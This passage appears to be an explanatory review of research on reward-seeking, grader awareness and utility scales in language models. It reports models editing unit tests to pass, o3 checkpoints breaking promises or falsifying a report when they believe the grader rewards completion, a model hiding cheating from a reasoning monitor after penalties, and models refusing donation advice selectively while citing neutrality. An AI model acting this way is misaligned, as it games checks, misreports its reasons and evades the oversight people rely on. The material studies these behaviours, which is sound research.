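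The model's proponents have since acknowledged that it omits a system's reflection on its own aims, which may be the largest influence. They also expect motives to keep changing after release if AI systems get better at remembering, learning and communicating with one another. But they maintain that motives are worth distinguishing, since models that behave alike in training may behave very differently later.

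The definition of a motive is loose enough to fit any behavior, since even "wants to turn left when the lights are on" counts as one. A reward function that gives an agent 1 for following its own policy has the same weakness. Ascribing a motive to a model is informative only if the motive predicts what the model will do in a new situation.

### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers changed this belief and measured whether the model's behaviour changed too, which tests whether the belief affects the behaviour.

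Their definition is broader than Turner's. It covers approval from graders in tests and from monitors after release. It also includes models that want approval only as a means to something else, so schemers would count as reward-seekers too.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest way to change the belief, but models recognise this as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised it when its grader and its users wanted different styles of code, and it submitted the users' style. Another model wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that. Written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to whether a model is trying to satisfy the grader. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

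Højmark and colleagues instead train the model further on sets of about 4,600 fictitious documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set describes OpenAI's automatic grader as giving higher marks to code that uses double quotation marks. The documents describe only what the grader or someone else prefers, never how AI models respond, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.

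### Why the beliefs have to conflict

Changing only what a model believes about the grader gives an ambiguous result. A model that wants to please users might learn that the grader likes double quotation marks, infer that users like them too, and start using them.

In early trials, researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote list comprehensions. But models in these trials changed their behaviour by roughly the same amount whoever the documents were about, so the change didn't reveal whom they were trying to please.

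The final method therefore gives the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. A second copy learns the opposite. The first copy will use double quotation marks more often than the second if the model follows its grader, and less often if it follows users.

Let $p$ be the share of answers in which the first copy uses double quotation marks, and $q$ the share for the second copy. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by comparing the logarithms of the odds:

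$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This is the log-odds gap, and it is positive when the model's behavior agrees with its grader. A plain difference in percentages would understate changes near 0% and 100%, where percentages have little room to change. For example, a rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds from 1 to 3, and a rise from 90% to 96.4% triples them from 9 to 27. Both give a gap of 1.1, although the first is a rise of 25 percentage points and the second only 6.4. The researchers in effect add one success and one failure to each count to avoid infinite values when a feature always or never appears.

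The experiment applies this to three style choices that nobody needs to have strong views on: list comprehensions or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The parties are the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law is a control because it should have little influence on how a model writes code.

### A check on models with known aims

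Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models whose aims they had chosen, to check whether it would point to the grader every time. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. When asked directly what they optimised for, the models named the intended party 99%, 82% and 94% of the time, respectively.

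On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. The grader-pleasing model used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when it believed that the grader wanted them and users wanted loops than when it believed the reverse.

The user-pleasing model was a partial failure, because it sided slightly with the grader over users on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to the model having learned its aim least well and having started from a version that already leaned towards graders. Training had at least moved it towards users. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence about a single model. A change in the gap during training is better evidence, because the same documents apply before and after.

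### OpenAI's o3 during training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that developed o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of two parties, a style feature and a direction of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each other party (users, leadership and EU law) grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on the two other main sets.

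Later checkpoints might just have recalled the documents better. The comparison with other parties doesn't fully rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and leadership will show no gap however well it recalls what each wants. Højmark and colleagues examined memory, longer reasoning and several other explanations separately, and found that none accounted for the growth.

The experiment with quotation marks tested a harmless behavior, so another version tested honesty. In one task, a supervisor lets the model finish a piece of code only if it promises never to use a certain editing tool, but the code can't be finished without that tool. One copy of the model learned from documents that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.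 The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's choice depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, it recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, then made the promise and used the tool anyway. In a second task, where the model can falsify a regulatory report, the difference was also small early in training and large late in training.

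The late checkpoint already broke promises close to 87% of the time without the documents, and the belief that the grader rewards completion left that rate roughly unchanged. But the belief that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promises, even though it had also learned that the leadership preferred a finished task. This suggests that the model's honesty could disappear if it came to believe that nobody was grading it.

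At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Therefore, only the difference between the two copies can be attributed to their beliefs about the grader and the leadership.

None of this quite meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. Breaking its promise lets the model complete the task as well as please the grader, so it isn't choosing reward over the task. One hand-picked transcript comes closer: a user asks for an odd number, extra text in the prompt reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint deliberately gives an even number. But a single transcript can't show that the model does this reliably. In a different experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave a model at Anthropic opportunities to rewrite its own reward function,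 and it did so in fewer than 1 in 500 of about 33,000 trials.

### Models that learned to cheat

A model that cheats on tests may have learned only that one trick, so cheating doesn't prove that it seeks reward. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where any solution that passed the unit tests counted as correct. Both models learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured whether these models had also become more responsive to graders in general.

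One experiment measured how much more often each model used list comprehensions on short Python tasks when it believed the grader wanted them than when it believed the grader wanted loops. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the difference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster.

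The documents don't mention editing tests, so a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change how it builds lists. The larger shift therefore suggests a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Both models learned to cheat in the same way, but they differ greatly in how far this tendency went, which no one could have predicted from knowing only that they edit tests.

### From checkpoints to released models

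The o3 results come from one training run and from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would have behaved. Safety training might have weakened the model's dependence on graders, or it might have taught the model that graders reward honesty. Both outcomes would produce the same behavior until that belief changed.

Most of the tasks were short programming tasks, chosen because labs train heavily on code and coding tasks contain clear signs of what counts as success. A model could seek reward on these tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The experiments also covered only four parties. A model might give more weight to something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

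Training on documents with millions of words about graders could also change a model in ways unrelated to the intended belief, and the researchers didn't check for this broadly. Models sometimes failed to apply what they had learned, especially in complex tasks, so finding no effect wouldn't show that a model doesn't seek reward. Most results also come from a single training run on each set of documents. When the researchers repeated one run five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%. However, the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so rates from independent sets would probably vary more.

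These doubts are mostly about the size of the effect. General side effects of training would not easily explain why a model breaks a promise 87% of the time in one condition and 9% in the other, when the documents differ mainly in who wants what. But Højmark and colleagues identified the model's belief about reward as the cause. Those beliefs were false, and no grader was updating the model during the tests.

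### Predictions of success inside a model

Behaviour is indirect evidence about what a model computes, so researchers also study models' internal activity. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched several models for internal signals that resemble the values used in reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

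They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict this value from the model's internal activity. Then they removed the probe's inputs, least important first, and found that it worked about as well with less than 1% of them. They call the remaining inputs value neurons. Value neurons exist in several models and occupy similar positions in models trained from the same original.

Before the model starts to answer, its value neurons predict modestly well whether the answer will be correct. The score is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a question the model will answer correctly than to one it will get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. By the end of the answer, their score was mostly above 0.8.

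A second group of neurons tracks whether the model is doing better or worse than expected. If the model has a 30% chance of success before it writes a paragraph and an 80% chance afterwards, the prediction error is +0.5, ignoring discounting. Xu and colleagues estimated these chances by having the model finish its answer many times from each point. They called the neurons that predict the errors "dopamine neurons", by analogy with cells in animal brains. In one example, such a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step, and in another it dipped when the model made a logical mistake.

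To test whether the model depends on its value neurons, researchers switched off 1% of the neurons in a single layer and measured how many mathematics problems it still solved. Before the change, it solved 75.2% of them.

| Layer | Value neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Switching off value neurons in layer 2 hardly affected factual recall. The score rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one question set and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. The damage is therefore fairly specific to reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because these neurons may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons.

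Even if the neurons do what their name suggests, the experiment doesn't show that the model wants to be right. A student can sense that an exam is going badly without caring about the mark. Switching off the neurons shows that the model needs them to solve problems, but testing for a motive would require raising the predicted value of one possible step and checking whether the model then chooses it.

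The researchers used an external program to choose steps based on the signal. For each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates, and the program kept the one with the highest predicted error, meaning the biggest improvement. This solved 72.3% of the problems on average over three models, compared with 67.3% for the next best method. So the models contain useful information about their chances of success that they don't fully use when they write normally. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they always pick the step with the highest expected reward.

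### Representations of the grader

Anthropic looked for something closer to a motive in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) reports that the model reasoned about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without putting this into words. This awareness increased during training, varied between kinds of coding task, and was lower in conditions resembling ordinary use.

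The researchers then used steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern of internal activity while the model runs. Subtracting the pattern for graders changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues, who summarise the results, report that it also lowered the reward the model earned in training.

This shows that a representation of the grader influences what the model does, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention a grader. We would expect reward to fall if the model uses this representation to score well, but steering can also make a model worse at its task for unrelated reasons, so the fall in reward is weaker evidence than the change in behaviour. Because awareness of graders was lower in ordinary use, an explanation that holds for a model's answers in training may not hold for its answers to users.

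### Penalising the written reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning is still the easiest way to look for its motives, but training on reward can make this method less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and lowered its reward when a second model found signs of cheating in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed it in its reasoning.

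The penalty taught the model, in part, to leave cheating out of its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Reasoning that mentioned cheating lost reward, and training therefore made such reasoning rarer, in the way that Turner describes. This could have happened without the model intending to hide anything or even knowing about the penalty. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

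## Tests of whether one utility scale fits language models' choices

People outside the lab that trained a language model seldom know what reward was used, let alone what the model believes about its grader. But they can ask the model to choose between outcomes, thousands of times if necessary, and look for a utility scale that fits its answers. Researchers calculate this scale from the finished model's choices, so it may differ from the reward developers used to train the model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against equating the reward models used in training with a language model's own values.

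Any complete and transitive set of choices fits some utility scale, so a fit is informative only if the choices could have failed to fit one.

### From pairwise choices to a scale

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse 73% of the time, and a horse over a parrot 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

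This is the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 1, with scores in place of Q-values. The percentages imply that the kayak scores ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.0 above the horse, and the horse ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5 above the parrot. The kayak is then 1.5 above the parrot, so the model should pick the kayak over the parrot 82% of the time. If it usually picks the parrot, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

The Thurstone model assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, which gives

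$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every variance is 0.5, the kayak is 0.61 above the horse and the horse 0.31 above the parrot. The prediction for kayak against parrot is again 82%, so in this case it makes no difference which formula the researchers use.

A real data set might have 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 possible pairs. A program searches for the scores that best fit the observed choices. Researchers usually leave some pairs out of the fit and check whether the scores predict the choices in those pairs.

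### Larger models fit one scale better

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. They then fitted a Thurstone model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome.

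The fitted scale predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, were rarer in larger models, and fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle in the largest ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

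These results bear on whether a scale can represent a model's choices and predict more choices of the same kind. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option more than 60% of the time.

The paper concludes that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. The museum question can't establish this causal claim, since a model might name the same painting in both formats only because it has read more praise of that painting.

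An experiment that changed a model's preferences gives slightly better evidence. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of free answers that matched the highest-utility option fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. This suggests that some of the free answers changed along with the choices, though the training could have changed both without either depending on the other.

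Mazeika and colleagues' best-known finding is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this ratio from curves fitted to the utilities of different numbers of lives, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that a single utility scale describes GPT-4o's choices.

### Cycles that one scale cannot produce

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one utility scale fits the choices of seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large survey of human moral judgments.

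Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time, then

$$p_{ik}\ \ge\ \max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})$$

In the earlier example, the model must pick the kayak over the parrot at least 73% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far, on average, the choices fell short of this condition. They then simulated how large the shortfall would be if all the choices came from one noisy scale. They assumed only that a wider gap between two items never makes the higher one less likely to be picked, so the simulation doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry curve or any other formula.

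For nearly every model and task, the shortfall was larger than chance could explain. In the Moral Machine task, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A question's wording and the order of its options are known to affect models' choices, and mixing several versions of a question can produce apparent cycles. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately for each of eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained. The typical excess was a negligible 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

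The test doesn't rule out as much as Chawla and colleagues say. Strong stochastic transitivity follows from a single scale if the noise is the same for every outcome, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 0.08, 0.08 and 3.92. The Thurstone formula gives 89% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 69% for A over C. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the three outcomes have a clear order. A true cycle like GPT-OSS's is stronger evidence against a single scale, because under the Thurstone model the outcome with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances are.

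A utility scale can predict a model's choices very accurately even when those choices contain systematic cycles. If a model ranks 50 items consistently, except that it always prefers the 20th item to the 10th, a scale predicts 1,224 of the 1,225 pairs correctly. But the 10th and 20th items form a cycle with each of the nine items ranked between them, and the same nine cycles appear every time the model is asked. These cycles make up only 0.05% of the 19,600 possible triples, so a cycle rate below 1% doesn't show that the remaining cycles are random. With 69 reversed pairs, the scale would still predict 94.4% of the pairs correctly.

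### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent orderings and that each answer comes from one of them. The mathematics is the same as in Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose a model is equally likely to use the order A, B, C, the order B, C, A or the order C, A, B. It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Its majority choices then form a cycle, even though every answer came from a consistent ordering.

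Their mixture model gives each ordering $k$ its own Bradley-Terry scores, a weight $\pi_k$ for how often it applies, and a probability $\alpha_k$ that the model just picks at random:

$$p_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

They summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings. Two orderings count as 2 if they are equally common, but as about 1.4 if one applies 90% of the time and the other 10%. The table gives their estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure had trouble converging.

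| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

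In 8 of the 28 cases, one ordering was enough. The four estimates that put the effective number of orderings above 4 are the least reliable. They require five orderings, the most the procedure allowed, and on simulated data with a known answer, the procedure recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

The single scale can fail the earlier test even when the estimate is 1.00. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering for the moral dilemmas, but its shortfall there still exceeded chance by about 3 percentage points. Something other than a mixture must explain that, perhaps noise that differs between items. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

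To check that the mixture's extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden comparisons at least as well as a single scale did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

Chawla and colleagues say that models behave "as if" they had these orderings and claim nothing about the mechanism. A model can need several orderings even when the question doesn't involve values. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three for city populations. Two of them put Denver third among the 50 cities and the most common one put it 41st, which looks like confusion about Denver. The orderings in the moral dilemmas therefore may not represent rival values, although human answers to the same dilemmas split into one ordering that protects children and pregnant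 women (59% of comparisons), another that protects doctors and executives (26%), and a small remainder.

### Prices that don't add up

Choices between two options reveal preferences only indirectly, so some systems ask a language model to express preferences as numbers. An assistant that books flights might ask how much a particular traveller would pay for each flight. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function can reproduce such numbers. The numbers are the model's estimates of a described person's preferences, not its own preferences.

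Suppose flight A costs $360 and flight B costs $220. The model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $450 for A and $290 for B. A is then worth $90 more than its price and B is worth $70 more, so B would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. Ford and colleagues also asked the model for this price change directly. If it answers that B could cost $30 more and still be as attractive as A, then B is the better flight according to that answer, but A is better according to its earlier estimates.

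Researchers asked each of six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, 15 times each, and calculated the utilities that best fit all the average answers. They assumed nothing about which features matter, so every item could have any value. All six models failed the overall test. Five failed for all nine combinations of product and customer description, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed for four.

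The remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotel rooms. An error of 2% of the rent would rarely change which apartment someone takes, but an error of 20% of the room price could easily change which hotel an assistant books. The two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

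This is a stricter test of representation than predicting held-out choices, because the sizes of the preferences have to agree as well as their order. It also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the customer, which a customer with a tight budget could violate without being inconsistent. People are also known to give different prices when the question changes. Ford and colleagues didn't test any people, so their results don't show that models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

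### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated utilities without relying on repeated choices alone. When a language model has to answer with a single letter, it gives each possible next word or symbol a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is exactly equivalent to adding random noise of a certain shape to each logit and picking the highest total:

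$$U_i=u_i+\tau\epsilon_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\epsilon_i$ is the noise. So the logits can serve as utilities, and researchers can read them directly from open-weight models.

The proof holds for any logits, even if the model's answer makes no sense. Describing the model as a noisy utility maximiser on a single question is therefore as uninformative as saying a robot is rewarded for following its own policy. The description becomes informative when the same utilities must fit the model's answers to many questions. Buchanan and Foster next tested whether one set of utilities could do this.

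Twelve language models chose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20% respectively. Every model was risk averse, though to different degrees. Their rankings were almost perfectly consistent, and they almost never preferred an investment with both a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation.

A single utility scale fit the models' choices less well when the presentation changed. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its estimated value. Adding a clearly worse investment C to a choice between A and B could also change how strongly a model preferred one to the other. This shouldn't happen with fixed utilities, because the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{(u_A-u_B)/\tau}$, which doesn't depend on C. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is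 fairly stable but their strength isn't, which affects choices only when the options are close.

Their models were much more consistent than those of Chawla and colleagues. One likely reason is that two numbers fully describe each investment, while pedestrians differ in age, job, sex and whether they are crossing legally. With more attributes, a model has more ways to weigh the same pair differently.

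According to Federal Reserve research by Cook and colleagues (2026), most models favour equal splits in games about dividing money, and more strongly than people do in similar experiments. Hiding the social setting moved the models' choices towards maximising the payoff. A scale fitted to one version of such a game could therefore mispredict choices in another version with the same amounts of money.

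Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. The fitted scale matches the training target here because the researchers designed the training to produce that scale.

### Utilities with named parts

Giving each outcome a single number predicts choices but doesn't make them easier to understand. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead fit a utility with three named parts from a psychological model of politeness. The language models had to pick what someone would tell a friend whose cake deserves, for example, one star out of five. The utility of each remark is a weighted sum of how informative it is, how kind it is, and how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

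Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the fitted weights in the expected directions, and by more than they do in people. The weights also predicted held-out answers with half the error of randomly chosen weights, though random weights are a weak baseline. Most people can use an explanation like "It put more weight on kindness than on information." As with reward decomposition, though, the researchers chose the parts, and a different set might fit just as well.

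Choices also depend on beliefs and mistakes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then fit the costs that best explain the decisions. This reduces the risk of mistaking an odd belief for an odd preference.

Preferences are harder to infer from choices in games with other players, because someone who contributes to a common fund may care about the others, expect them to return the favour, or have misjudged them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated preferences and mistakes together in three games about shared resources. Their utility function has weights for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters allow for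 short-sighted planning, repeating the previous move and random slips.

The models also took 15 standard behavioural economics tests of the same preferences. Preferences estimated from these tests didn't consistently predict how the models played the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

The games reveal something that carries over to new situations and that the questionnaires miss. This may not be purely preference, because the fitted models also include habits and errors. As Armstrong and Mindermann argue, behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how poorly it pursues it, so the separation here depends on which mistakes Abels and colleagues allowed for.

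### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined how far a scale predicts behaviour outside the choices used to build it, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked five leading models, which they don't name, to compare 72 entities a user might donate money to. When the models ranked 36 of these entities in a single answer, the order was almost the same as when they compared them in pairs, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

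They then measured several kinds of behaviour in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Relationship to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Recommending one of two entities for a donation | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models |
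| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly better for preferred entities in two models, slightly worse in one, no clear difference in two |
| Harder tasks with tools, for the same purpose | No significant difference in any model |

Asking a model which organisation it prefers is almost the same as asking which one to donate to, so the near-perfect match for donation advice is less impressive than it looks. The refusals are more informative. A user who gets a refusal can't tell that the model would have given more information about a different organisation.

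The models' stated reasons for refusing also varied with how much they liked the entity. When three of the models refused to advise on the entities they liked least, they cited the need to stay neutral in 27% to 30% of cases. For the entities they liked most, they cited it in only 1% or 2% of cases and nearly always said that the decision was personal. Neutrality is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the refusals, since the models cited it mainly for entities they disliked.

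The differences on the reading questions were tiny. One of the two models that did better for its favourites answered 89.5% of questions correctly for its most preferred entity and 88.9% for its least preferred. The harder tasks used only ten entities per model, too few to detect an effect that small. All of this evidence is correlational, and Slama and colleagues think the preferences probably reflect associations learned from text rather than goals the models pursue.

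### Offering a model what it prefers

A direct test of whether preferences cause behaviour is to change what a model's work will lead to and see whether the work changes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted a Thurstone scale to each model's choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting government policies. The scales predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, with a minimum of 88.9%.

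Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's scale in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

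Zhou and Ackerman repeated the comparison with other prompt changes to check whether the models could write better when given a reason to, and whether the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An added plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
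| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from an even split, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The preferred outcome did not clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort did in 25. The plea also made essays about 17 words longer on average, while the preferred outcome added 0.3 words.

Several other explanations don't hold up well. Larger differences in utility had no more effect than smaller ones, so the problem probably wasn't that the offers were too weak. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. The models weren't already doing their best, since the plea for effort produced better work than a prompt that the preferred outcomes couldn't beat.

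The models may not have believed the offer. In a comment on *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a forum post about the experiment, a reader pointed out that it is hard to convey that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. The models did poorer work for harmful causes, so they didn't ignore the sponsor altogether. But developers train models not to assist with harm, so the poorer work might be a reaction to the wording and have little to do with the cause's place on the model's utility scale. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models.

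Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress any effect of their preferences on the quality of their work. A human translator might think one charity far better than another and still translate equally well for both. If so, a model could have real preferences that show up only when its instructions allow them to influence its response, such as when someone asks for advice.

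A utility scale can predict 94% of a model's choices without explaining how hard the model tries. Choosing between two outcomes requires judging which is better, and a model can learn to do that from text without learning to work towards the better outcome. By contrast, changing what a model believed about its grader had a large effect on its behaviour in Højmark and colleagues' tests. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks were different, but both experiments tested a supposed cause by changing it and measuring the effect on behaviour, and predicting choices correctly can't replace that test.

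## Evidence from the brain on single and multiple reward signals

Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals and people, but they have no written reward function to check their guesses against. They can still record brain activity while an animal learns and chooses, and look for signals that behave like the quantities in reinforcement learning. The best known of these signals comes from dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release dopamine in many other regions.

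### Prediction errors in dopamine neurons

A reward prediction error measures how much better or worse things have just gone than the agent expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the latest step, $V(s)$ is the return the agent expected before that step, and $V(s')$ is the return it expects afterwards. Q-learning uses the same kind of difference. When the delivery robot turned left, the difference was 7.1 − 8.0 = −0.9.

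Suppose a monkey sees a light, then gets juice worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so just before it does, the monkey expects almost no reward.

| | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

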